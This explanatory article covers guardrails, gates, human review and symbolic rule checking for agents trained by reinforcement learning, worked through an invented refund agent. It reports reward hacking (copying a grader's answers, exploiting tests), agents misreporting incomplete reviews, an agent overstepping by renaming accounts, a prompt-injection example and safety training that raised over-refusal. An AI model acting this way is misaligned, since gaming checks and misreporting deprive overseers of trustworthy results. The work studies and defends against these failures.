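# Guardrails, human review and orchestration in systems built around agents trained by reinforcement learning

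## Agents trained by reinforcement learning and the system around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using software tools to look things up and change things. Developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Whoever deploys the agent usually adds guardrails, which are automatic checks that can stop or change what it does, and often requires a person to review the work at certain points before it proceeds. Larger systems split a task among several agents and fix the format of the messages between them.

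Engineers can add guardrails, human review and orchestration after training, or they can train the model with some of them already in place. The difference matters because a model trained with a check in place adapts to it.

### The basic terms

In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools: one reads an order, one issues a refund and one sends an email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the 40 dollars back.

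The trained model inside this agent is the *policy*, a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the policy. It gives the model the customer's message and a list of tools, keeps the memory, holds the permissions and carries out the tool calls. A language model only produces text. When that text is a refund request, money moves only if the harness passes the request to the payment system, so the harness can block any refund the model requests. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at the task. Here it consists of the customer's message, the call that opens the order, the order itself, the refund call, the payment system's confirmation and the email.

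*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes earlier reinforcement learning for language models as a decision process of length one, in which the model sees a prompt, gives a response and receives a score, and the episode ends. In *agentic* reinforcement learning, the episode continues after the first response. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, and the agent sees only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. For example, the order record may show the kettle and its price but not the refund the customer got by telephone yesterday. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance.

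This account divides actions into text for someone to read and tool calls that fetch information or change something. Text doesn't directly change the outside world, but it can still have consequences. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is approved, no database changes, but the shop may find it hard to retract the statement, and a safeguard that inspects only tool calls would miss it. A single action may also combine several smaller ones. An action called "handle the return" could open the order, pay the refund and send the email, so what a check can catch depends on whether it inspects the combined action or each part.

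The *reward* is the score. In the survey's formulation the agent can receive a reward when it completes the task, smaller rewards for progress along the way (*process rewards*), and zero at all other steps. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, $\tau$ is a trajectory, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the sixth step counts for about 0.95. The designers have to convey everything they care about to the agent through $R$. If $R$ depends only on whether the customer was refunded the right amount, it doesn't penalize the agent for opening three strangers' orders along the way.

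### How a score changes the policy

A common way to turn scores into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the policy tries the kettle complaint four times and the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives *advantages* of +1, −1, −1 and +1. It then makes every token (word fragment) that the policy produced in the first and fourth attempts more likely, and those in the other two less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group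 contributes nothing to the update.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate varies with the size of the group, the spread of the rewards and the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four in that formula would change the ±1 above to ±0.87. Four attempts is also a very small group. Because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than the older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The DeepSeekMath team, which trained a model to answer mathematics questions, drew 64 samples for each question. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the same comparison to whole trajectories of an agent that uses tools, giving each trajectory one score and one advantage.

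One advantage for a whole trajectory is a blunt instrument. Let the shop's scoring rule give 1 if a test database shows a refund of the correct amount and a confirmation to the customer, and 0 otherwise, and let the four attempts run like this:

1. The agent opens the order, refunds 40 dollars and emails a confirmation.
2. It emails an apology and never issues the refund.
3. It opens the order, misplaces a digit and refunds 400 dollars.
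4. It takes the amount from the customer's message, refunds 40 dollars without opening the order, and emails a confirmation.

Attempt four succeeded by luck, because the agent paid without opening the order and would have paid 90 dollars if the customer had asked for 90. It still earns the same +1 as the careful attempt, and the update makes the agent more likely to pay without looking. Unchecked shortcuts of this kind can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Process rewards could separate the two attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. But someone would have to think of scoring whether the agent opens the order, and they could equally well write a check that enforces it.

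### Four patterns around the trained agent

Such checks are part of what Zhang and colleagues call architectural patterns for deployment. In one short subsection near the end of their survey (6.5), they name four patterns that they say are common regardless of domain.

Deployed systems, on their account, have several layers of guardrails: checks on inputs, clean-up of outputs, and a *sandbox*, which is a closed-off environment where tool calls and code can run without reaching anything else. In the shop, an input check might reject a refund request with a malformed order number. A *gate* is a guardrail that sits directly in front of an action and allows, blocks or replaces it. The shop could have one that blocks any refund for an order the agent has not opened.

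Human oversight "remains essential" where stakes or uncertainty are high. Human corrections are rare but accurate, so they compensate for delayed, sparse or noisy rewards. Review can happen before an action, as when a clerk approves a $900 refund, or afterwards, as when an auditor reads last week's emails. The model's own confidence or a separate uncertainty detector often triggers the review.

The third pattern is hierarchy, in which an *orchestrator* divides the work and *sub-agents* carry out the parts. In a bigger shop, one agent might handle the complaint as a whole while others look up the order, check the returns policy and write the email. Zhang and colleagues say that hierarchy helps with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which decision or agent led to the reward, and makes the system easier to expand.

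The last claim concerns *communication protocols*, the published formats and rules that agents working together use to exchange messages. Fixed protocols are stable and predictable. According to the survey, channels that the agents learn for themselves adapt better but need stronger constraints to prevent strange behaviour.

The subsection supports its four claims with arguments and citations but no measurements. It doesn't report accident rates with and without a guardrail, count reviewers' errors, or compare a hierarchy with a single agent on the same task. That is a fair choice of emphasis for a survey mainly about how reinforcement learning improves agents, but it leaves the claims as hypotheses, and some are less definite than they sound. In credit assignment, for example, an orchestrator's sub-tasks provide natural places to attach a reward, but they also add possible sources of error.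 If an email quotes the wrong sum, the fault may lie with the agent that read the order, the one that wrote the text, or the orchestrator that passed the figure along. Similarly, human corrections are accurate only if reviewers keep reading what they approve, which a clerk may stop doing after hundreds of refunds in a day.

### Independent of which training?

Zhang and colleagues write that guardrails "operate independently of the RL optimization loop", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They then list two ways to build them: reinforcement learning itself, with rewards that encourage a model to reason safely, and external modules that monitor reinforcement learning as it runs, for which they give Amazon's cloud service AWS Bedrock as the example. The claim of independence is true of a guardrail that checks the format of an order number, but not of a reward for safe reasoning, which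 is part of the training loop.

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a *guard model*, a separate model that labels another model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The guard writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and is rewarded for keeping to the required format and matching the correct label. The training method is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from each score but does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 would give advantages of ±0.5. This training does not change the weights of the model being guarded, so the safeguard remains external to it.

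The other citation is ambiguous because two entries in the survey's reference list share its label. The entry about safety is *RealSafe-R1*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who used no reinforcement learning in their safety training. They trained smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to imitate 15,000 examples in which the model thinks about a harmful request and then refuses it. The paper mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible extension. In the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, the average harm score under an automated attack called PAIR fell from 0.73 to 0.27. But the share of harmless questions that this version answered in full also fell, from 94.0% to 79.2%, and in the version with 7 billion parameters it fell from 90.0% to 9.6%. The paper calls the rise in refusals slight, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the 7-billion-parameter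 version. Because this safeguard is trained into the policy, an operator who dislikes the result has no separate component to adjust, as there would be with an external filter that blocked too much, and would have to train the model further.

For the agent, whether a safeguard takes part in the agent's own training matters far more than whether reinforcement learning was used at some point to develop the safeguard. There are three arrangements to distinguish.

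### Three places for a safeguard

Developers may add a safeguard only after training. Suppose the shop trains its agent without any checks and then installs the gate that blocks refunds for unopened orders. The gate stops the fourth kind of attempt from its first day, but it does not change the weights, so the agent keeps the habit and the gate has to catch it every time. The policy also has not been trained to handle being blocked, so it might open the order and try again, repeat the same call, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. On the other hand, the policy has not been optimised against this gate, so any mismatch that lets a bad refund through is accidental. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a real safeguard outside the model. The developers rated the model's safety as moderate by itself, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as superior when combined with a risk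 control system. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns harmful answers more than harmful actions.

The gate can also be active during training. It then sits between the agent and its practice environment, and the next state depends on the gate's output, $g(s_t, a_t)$, instead of on the action that the policy chose. If attempt four is rerun with this gate, the agent requests the refund, receives an error, opens the order, requests the refund again, succeeds and scores 1. The policy gets useful practice at recovering from a block. But the reward still depends only on the outcome, and GRPO gives the whole trajectory its advantage of +1, including the tokens of the call that the gate refused, so nothing discourages the blocked attempt. If the shop later removes the gate because it "never causes problems", the agent can again issue refunds without opening the order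 first. If a gate instead replaces an action without notifying the agent, say by cutting a refund of 400 dollars to 40, it is also unclear which of the two actions the update should credit. Theory on modified actions addresses this question.

Alternatively, the reward can include the safeguard's verdict. If the shop subtracts 0.5 from any attempt in which the gate had to block something, the scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, the mean falls to 0.375, and the advantages are about +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. The offending attempt is still above average, so the update still strengthens it, but by less. The penalty's effect depends on how the rest of the group scored. In this group, the penalty would have to exceed two thirds of a point to make the fourth attempt's advantage negative. If the other three attempts had all scored 1, any penalty would make it negative, and the size would make almost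 no difference. Deductions of 0.01 and 0.5 would both give an advantage of about −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size out.

Including a gate's verdict in the reward also rewards the policy for passing the gate by any means. If the gate checks only that some order has been read before each refund, the agent earns the same reward for opening any order as for opening the right one. A clean record on a check the agent was trained to pass is therefore weaker evidence than the same record on a check that played no part in its training, which is the main argument for keeping at least one check out of the reward.

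The arrangements can be combined. A gate may block actions in training, feed into the reward and stay on in deployment, or a guard model may score trajectories only in training. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a company has chosen. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed public material up to May 2026 on two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. That material describes how their agents run in parallel and where the harness sets limits, but does not state whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train the models to coordinate with one another.

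## What training leaves unsolved when an agent is deployed

Reinforcement learning makes a policy better at earning its reward in its training environment, but the online shop needs more than that from its customer-service agent. The table lists six gaps that can remain even after training has gone well, each with an example from the shop and the usual safeguard.

| Gap | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
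| The reward omits part of what the shop wants | The score covers the refund but not whose records the agent opened | Guardrails on actions |
| Conditions differ from training | The shop starts selling in euros | Input checks, a sandbox, handing odd cases to a person |
| The agent has lost the habit of declining | No order matches the complaint, and the agent pays anyway | A human verification point for uncertain cases |
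| Some actions are irreversible | The agent emails one customer's address to another | A gate or an approval before the action |
| Feedback is late, scarce or noisy | A wrong refund comes to light weeks later in the accounts | Human corrections, confirmations from other systems |
| Small errors compound | A misread digit passes from the order to the refund to the email | Checks between steps, shorter tasks for sub-agents |

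### Rewards that leave something out

Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, and leaves any behaviour the reward doesn't measure to chance. Reward hacking gets easier when the agent can read files and run code, because it may be able to access the scoring procedure.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave thirteen models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, that they could solve honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to pick certain identifiers out of a 50-megabyte log. It listed the folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them, using two tool calls instead of about eight. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The rate was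 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but afterwards learned mainly from examples. This difference fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, and the Claude models that scored zero also went through some reinforcement learning.

Newer agents did far worse in a different test. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents run small machine-learning experiments unsupervised. In one task, every row of data identifies its source, such as a device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data. An agent can raise its public score by averaging a source's known values instead of finding the underlying pattern, but this method fails on hidden data from new sources. Two language models acting as judges classed 57.1%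 of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

It is debatable whether that label fits all those runs. The only goal in the basic prompt was the best public score, and looking up a known device is sensible if the same devices will appear again. The other half of the runs are harder to excuse because their prompt included a warning against exactly this kind of overlap. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

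The gap between an exploit rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one benchmark and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the other is weak evidence of how the two models differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, advises against pooling such figures. A rate depends on whether the agent could inspect the tests and on the rule for what counts as an exploit.

Changing the environment in Thaman's benchmark removed most exploits without changing the models' weights. The hardened version restricted access to files, checked outputs more strictly and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

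### How cheating blurs the measurement of ability

Operators also need to know how large a task they can give an agent, and reward hacking makes that hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports a *50% time horizon*, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tests models on over a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

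In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid exploits in trial submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data left. METR considers none of these figures robust.

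The first method may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without a shortcut. The second credits it with work it didn't do. Together, they give an operator an estimate between a day and a half and nearly seven weeks of work. METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

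### Conditions unlike training

Training scores the policy only in situations that the training environment produces. When the shop starts selling in euros, the agent responds to "refund 40" with whatever its weights make likely, even though training never scored that case. The behaviour may carry over well, but good results in familiar conditions don't guarantee it.

Thaman provides indirect evidence. Each task had a harder version with the same interface and shortcuts, but a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates were higher on the harder versions for all thirteen models, rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase was too small to be statistically significant by itself. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, the exploit rate jumped at a length of five, where the agent first meets a step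 that it can't check for itself. The benchmark doesn't establish that the harder versions lay outside the models' training, but it does show that a clean record on easy cases is weak evidence about hard ones.

Input checks help with changes that someone foresaw, such as an unrecognized currency code. For other changes, the shop depends on a person or program to flag the case as odd.

### Losing the habit of declining

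Some requests can't be answered, and an agent should say so. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studies how training makes models less likely to do this. The usual reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining, so training favours the guess.

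In one study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. The researchers then tested the models on problems with no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. On one set written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and 8% after it.

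The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and give a reward of 1 for declining those. Suppose a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability $c$ if it were answerable. Answering earns $(1-u)c$ on average and declining earns $u$. With $c = 0.5$, declining earns more once $u$ exceeds one third. After training on this mixture, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on a standard set of school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model hardly responded to the 10% mixture and needed about 30% of the problems to be unanswerable.

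Shi and colleagues also report that the effect spread to factual questions, where the Qwen model declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. But they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so a model that declined nearly every factual question would have scored the same 99%. The training data were also imperfect. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% did not qualify.

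Another limit is that the model is rewarded for declining only when the problem has no answer. If a problem is answerable but too hard for the model, declining still gets zero reward. A shop agent trained this way might decline when no order exists but still guess when it can't make sense of a real order. To teach it to ask for help in the second case, training must reward asking, or at least penalize it less than a wrong answer.

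### Actions without an undo, and results without a receipt

Practice environments reset after each training attempt, restoring the test database to its starting state, so the only consequence of a mistaken 400-dollar refund is one low score. The reward may also fail to distinguish minor failures from serious ones. If every success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, a policy that fails once in a hundred attempts has an expected reward of 0.99, whether the failure is an unsent email or a deleted customer database.

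*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the log revealed the mistake, but the agent acted on neither. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account name. A gate on changes to user accounts could have stopped the renaming, which had nothing to do with the task.

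Feedback can also mislead an agent that does react to it. Suppose the shop's payment system pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell this from a failed payment, and if it tries again, the customer is paid twice. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Conventional software solves this with an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, adding such keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The harness has to handle the keys carefully, because a language model writes its request afresh each time and a key computed from the old wording may not match the new one. False but plausible results are even harder for agents to handle. In a third study they cite, agents flagged an explicit tool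 error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

The same weakness limits training on real cases. GRPO needs several scored attempts at the same task, but the agent gets only one attempt at a real customer's complaint. It may not be possible to score that attempt until weeks later, when the accounts fail to balance. Customer feedback is an unreliable basis for the score, because customers who received too much money seldom write in and an angry message may be about the courier rather than the agent.

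### Small errors over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $N$ steps right with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, the probability of getting every step right is about 90% for 10 steps and about 37% for 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

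$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 steps. Small gains in reliability per step therefore make much longer tasks feasible, but a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without error still requires 99.99% reliability per step.

The independence assumption leaves out how errors cluster. With an average error rate of 1% per step, an agent's success rate on 100-step tasks could be 99%, if it fails at every step of one task in a hundred and never fails in the others, or zero, if it makes exactly one error in every task. The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake.

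One source of dependence between errors is the agent's own record of earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task: look up a word in a supplied list, add its number to a running total, and repeat. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would still have been 86% after 15 turns. They then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so earlier errors made later ones more likely.

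Repairing errors makes permanent failure less likely. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses invented rates. At each step, a correct run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent failure. An agent that never repairs its errors has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, its chance of avoiding permanent failure rises to about 60%.

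In practice, agents may correct few errors. The same team examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief. These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents recover and succeed. Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the runs, and the team has not yet compared its annotations with those of human annotators.

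Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life, and its 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines during a task, as Zhao recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). But a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. If half of all tasks are trivial for the agent and half carry a constant risk, the long tasks it completes will mostly be trivial ones, so the average risk will appear to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task.

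Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If every task of a given length has a 50% chance of success, two runs both succeed 25% of the time, whereas if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time. In METR's public data, this method showed no clear sign of declining risk for any model. In an older release, it pointed to rising risk for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

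An operator therefore can't get a reliable success rate for a whole task by multiplying the per-step rate by itself. Checks between steps help if they get the underlying error fixed, and splitting the task helps if each part starts from correct information. *LEAD* (2026), which tested models on long puzzles without external tools, treats such splitting as a precondition for stable performance, because larger models make fewer errors per step but still accumulate them.

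### Would better training close the gaps?

Some of these gaps may well be signs of immature training. Models began refusing again when training rewarded refusals, and practice in more varied environments should leave fewer situations unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely in models that reason at length before answering. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out even four steps of the addition task in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100.

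Reward hacking looks harder to train away. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same harness. Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but this also rewards cheating that is harder to detect, as does including a gate's verdict in the reward. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If METR sees much less misbehaviour in future models, it might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

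Better training also leaves some failures. If an agent gets each step right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, a company that handles 10,000 cases a month, each 100 steps long, would still get about 100 cases wrong.

Other needs would remain even if the policy made no mistakes. A shop may have to reverse a refund that was correct on the evidence at the time, because the customer later finds that the kettle works. Whether it can depends on the payment provider and the records the harness kept. Restoring the agent to an earlier state is not a general substitute. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

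Someone also has to answer for what happened, which requires a record independent of the agent's own account. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Faults in the harness can also make it harder to tell what caused a failure. In 26 of 58 runs in one public data set, a content filter shut down the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and 21 of them were labeled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator. Training the agents to give better answers would not correct this fault.

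Training an agent to be accurate does not give it authority. A policy could learn to predict almost perfectly whether the manager would approve a 900-dollar refund and still have no right to approve it. The manager can also change the agent's limit after training. If the manager lowers it from 500 dollars to 200, the weights still reflect the old limit, but a gate that reads the current limit applies it to the next refund.

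## Guardrails outside the trained model

Guardrails work outside the trained model and make automatic, case-by-case decisions about what the agent receives, proposes or produces. Operators can usually keep the same guardrails when they replace the model. Safety training instead changes the model's weights so that, for example, the model proposes bad refunds less often. Access permissions fix in advance which tools and records the agent can reach, so an agent without a refund tool can't issue a refund. Human approval leaves the decision about a particular action to a person.

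The borders between guardrails, permissions and human review are not sharp. A rule that the agent may open only the current customer's orders is a permission if the database enforces it and a guardrail if the harness does. A gate can also send doubtful cases to a clerk for review.

### One refund, from message to email

Suppose the complaint about the 40-dollar kettle ends with a pasted paragraph that tells the agent to refund 400 dollars. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in text that the agent reads. The input check confirms that the order number is well formed, finds none of the known attack phrases it screens for, and passes the message on.

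The agent opens the order and, following the planted instruction, requests a refund of 400 dollars. The gate compares the amount with the price in the order database, blocks the call and returns an error explaining why. The agent tries again with 40 dollars. The gate confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that nobody has refunded it before and that the amount is within the agent's limit, so it allows the call.

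The harness runs the refund tool in a sandbox that can reach only the payment system, so a fault in the tool's code can't delete the customer database. But the sandbox doesn't make the refund reversible, because the payment to the customer happens outside it. Finally, the agent writes an email, and an output check compares the amount in the email with the payment system's confirmation and looks for other customers' addresses.

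These checks work with different information. The input check runs before the agent has proposed anything, while the gate receives the exact call and can query the database. The output check can stop a false email but runs too late to prevent a wrong refund. The gate therefore matters most for irreversible actions, and the main design question is how it decides whether to allow a call.

### Rules that check stated conditions

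*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *neural* guardrails, in which a trained model judges the case, from *symbolic* ones, in which ordinary code tests a stated condition. It considers six kinds of symbolic guardrail, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation (testing a tool call against data) | Allow a refund only if the order belongs to the customer |
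| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block refunds until the agent has opened the order |
| Information flow | Keep other customers' records from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the harness, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | Send a fixed text after a refund, with the sum filled in |

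To find out how much of a policy such rules can enforce, the team reviewed the written policies for three simulated agents: an airline customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. A language model had generated the medical policy, so it may not match what a hospital would require. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Only five of those 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build.

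The other requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or matters of judgement. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A substitute rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation" would be easy to enforce, but it would turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back".

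Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without symbolic guardrails, keeping the full policy in the prompt both times. On 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, the unguarded agent broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. With GPT-5, the rate was 21% for the car assistant and 23% for medical records. The guardrails reduced all these rates to zero, but this follows from the design, because they reject every call that would break one of these rules and the experiment counted no other kind of violation.

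With guardrails, measured completion of the airline tasks rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, though neither change was statistically significant. Completion of the in-car tasks rose significantly, from 59% to 72%. Completion of the medical records tasks rose from 59% to 67%, but an unguarded agent with the benchmark's original, more general tools completed 64%, too close to 67% to tell the two apart. The team attributes the increases to the error message a blocked agent receives, which names the broken rule and lets the agent try something else, whereas an unguarded agent finishes with the wrong result.

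The guarded cancellation tool checks who owns a ticket using a customer number that the agent supplies as an extra argument. This weakens the protection against a hostile user, because an agent that has read the ticket could copy the owner's number from it and pass the check. Taking the number from the customer's login would be safer.

### Checking a plan before the first step

A gate that checks one call at a time may block the agent only after earlier steps have led it into a dead end. Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*, 2026) has the agent write a plan first and checks the whole plan before any tool runs.

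The plan is a small program with branches. In one example, it looks up an airline booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline also forbids cancelling a trip after any of its flights has flown. Soteria writes this rule as a formula over the record of tool calls:

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\;\;\exists c':\text{NoFlown}\quad c'\prec c\;\wedge\;c'.\text{id}=c.\text{id}\;\wedge\;c'.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

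Before each cancellation, an earlier call must have checked the same booking and confirmed that no flight had flown. The example plan never makes that check, so the verifier, a program-proving tool called Dafny, rejects the plan and reports the missing check to the planner. Dafny also checks that each tool call meets that tool's requirements and that no branch gets stuck. The planner has eight retries in the main experiment. If it still fails, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.

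The agent may also depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call against the same formulas at run time. The agent receives the remaining steps of the plan as a guide to what it could do instead.

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks covering airline service, online retail, and file and document work from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with no guardrail, with a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails), and with two monitors that enforce written rules (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). Soteria had no violations, while the best of the others kept 93% of tasks free of them. With Claude Opus 4.6, completion rose from 64% without a guardrail to 88% on the airline tasks, and from 53.5% to 90.4% in retail. The additional planning raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to about 80.

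On Toolathlon, however, the same model completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any guardrail. The paper still counts this as an improvement because its success rate includes only tasks completed without a violation, which lowers the unguarded agent's score to 11.6%. Whether an operator should agree depends on how serious the rules are. One rule requires the agent to read back every file it has written, and breaking it is much less serious than paying the wrong customer.

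The team also added Soteria's parts one at a time. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations, verification cut these to 10, and reusable sub-plans raised them to 12. Violations fell to zero only when the monitor was switched on. The guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, which gates each call, while the plan mainly helps the agent finish its task. In one retail task, Opus made the exchange when it had a plan. Unguarded, it looked up the customer, the order and the product, then handed the customer to a human.

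Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, may be small for weaker models. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success without violations and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Following a procedure to its end

Blocking also fails when the agent doesn't know what to do next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a simple flight under the supervision of DynaGuard, a language-model judge. The judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the customer's confirmation. In another task, a traveller asked for business class on a short flight, which the company manual allowed only for urgent reasons. Agents without a guardrail often invented an urgent reason. AgentSpec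 correctly blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without any booking.

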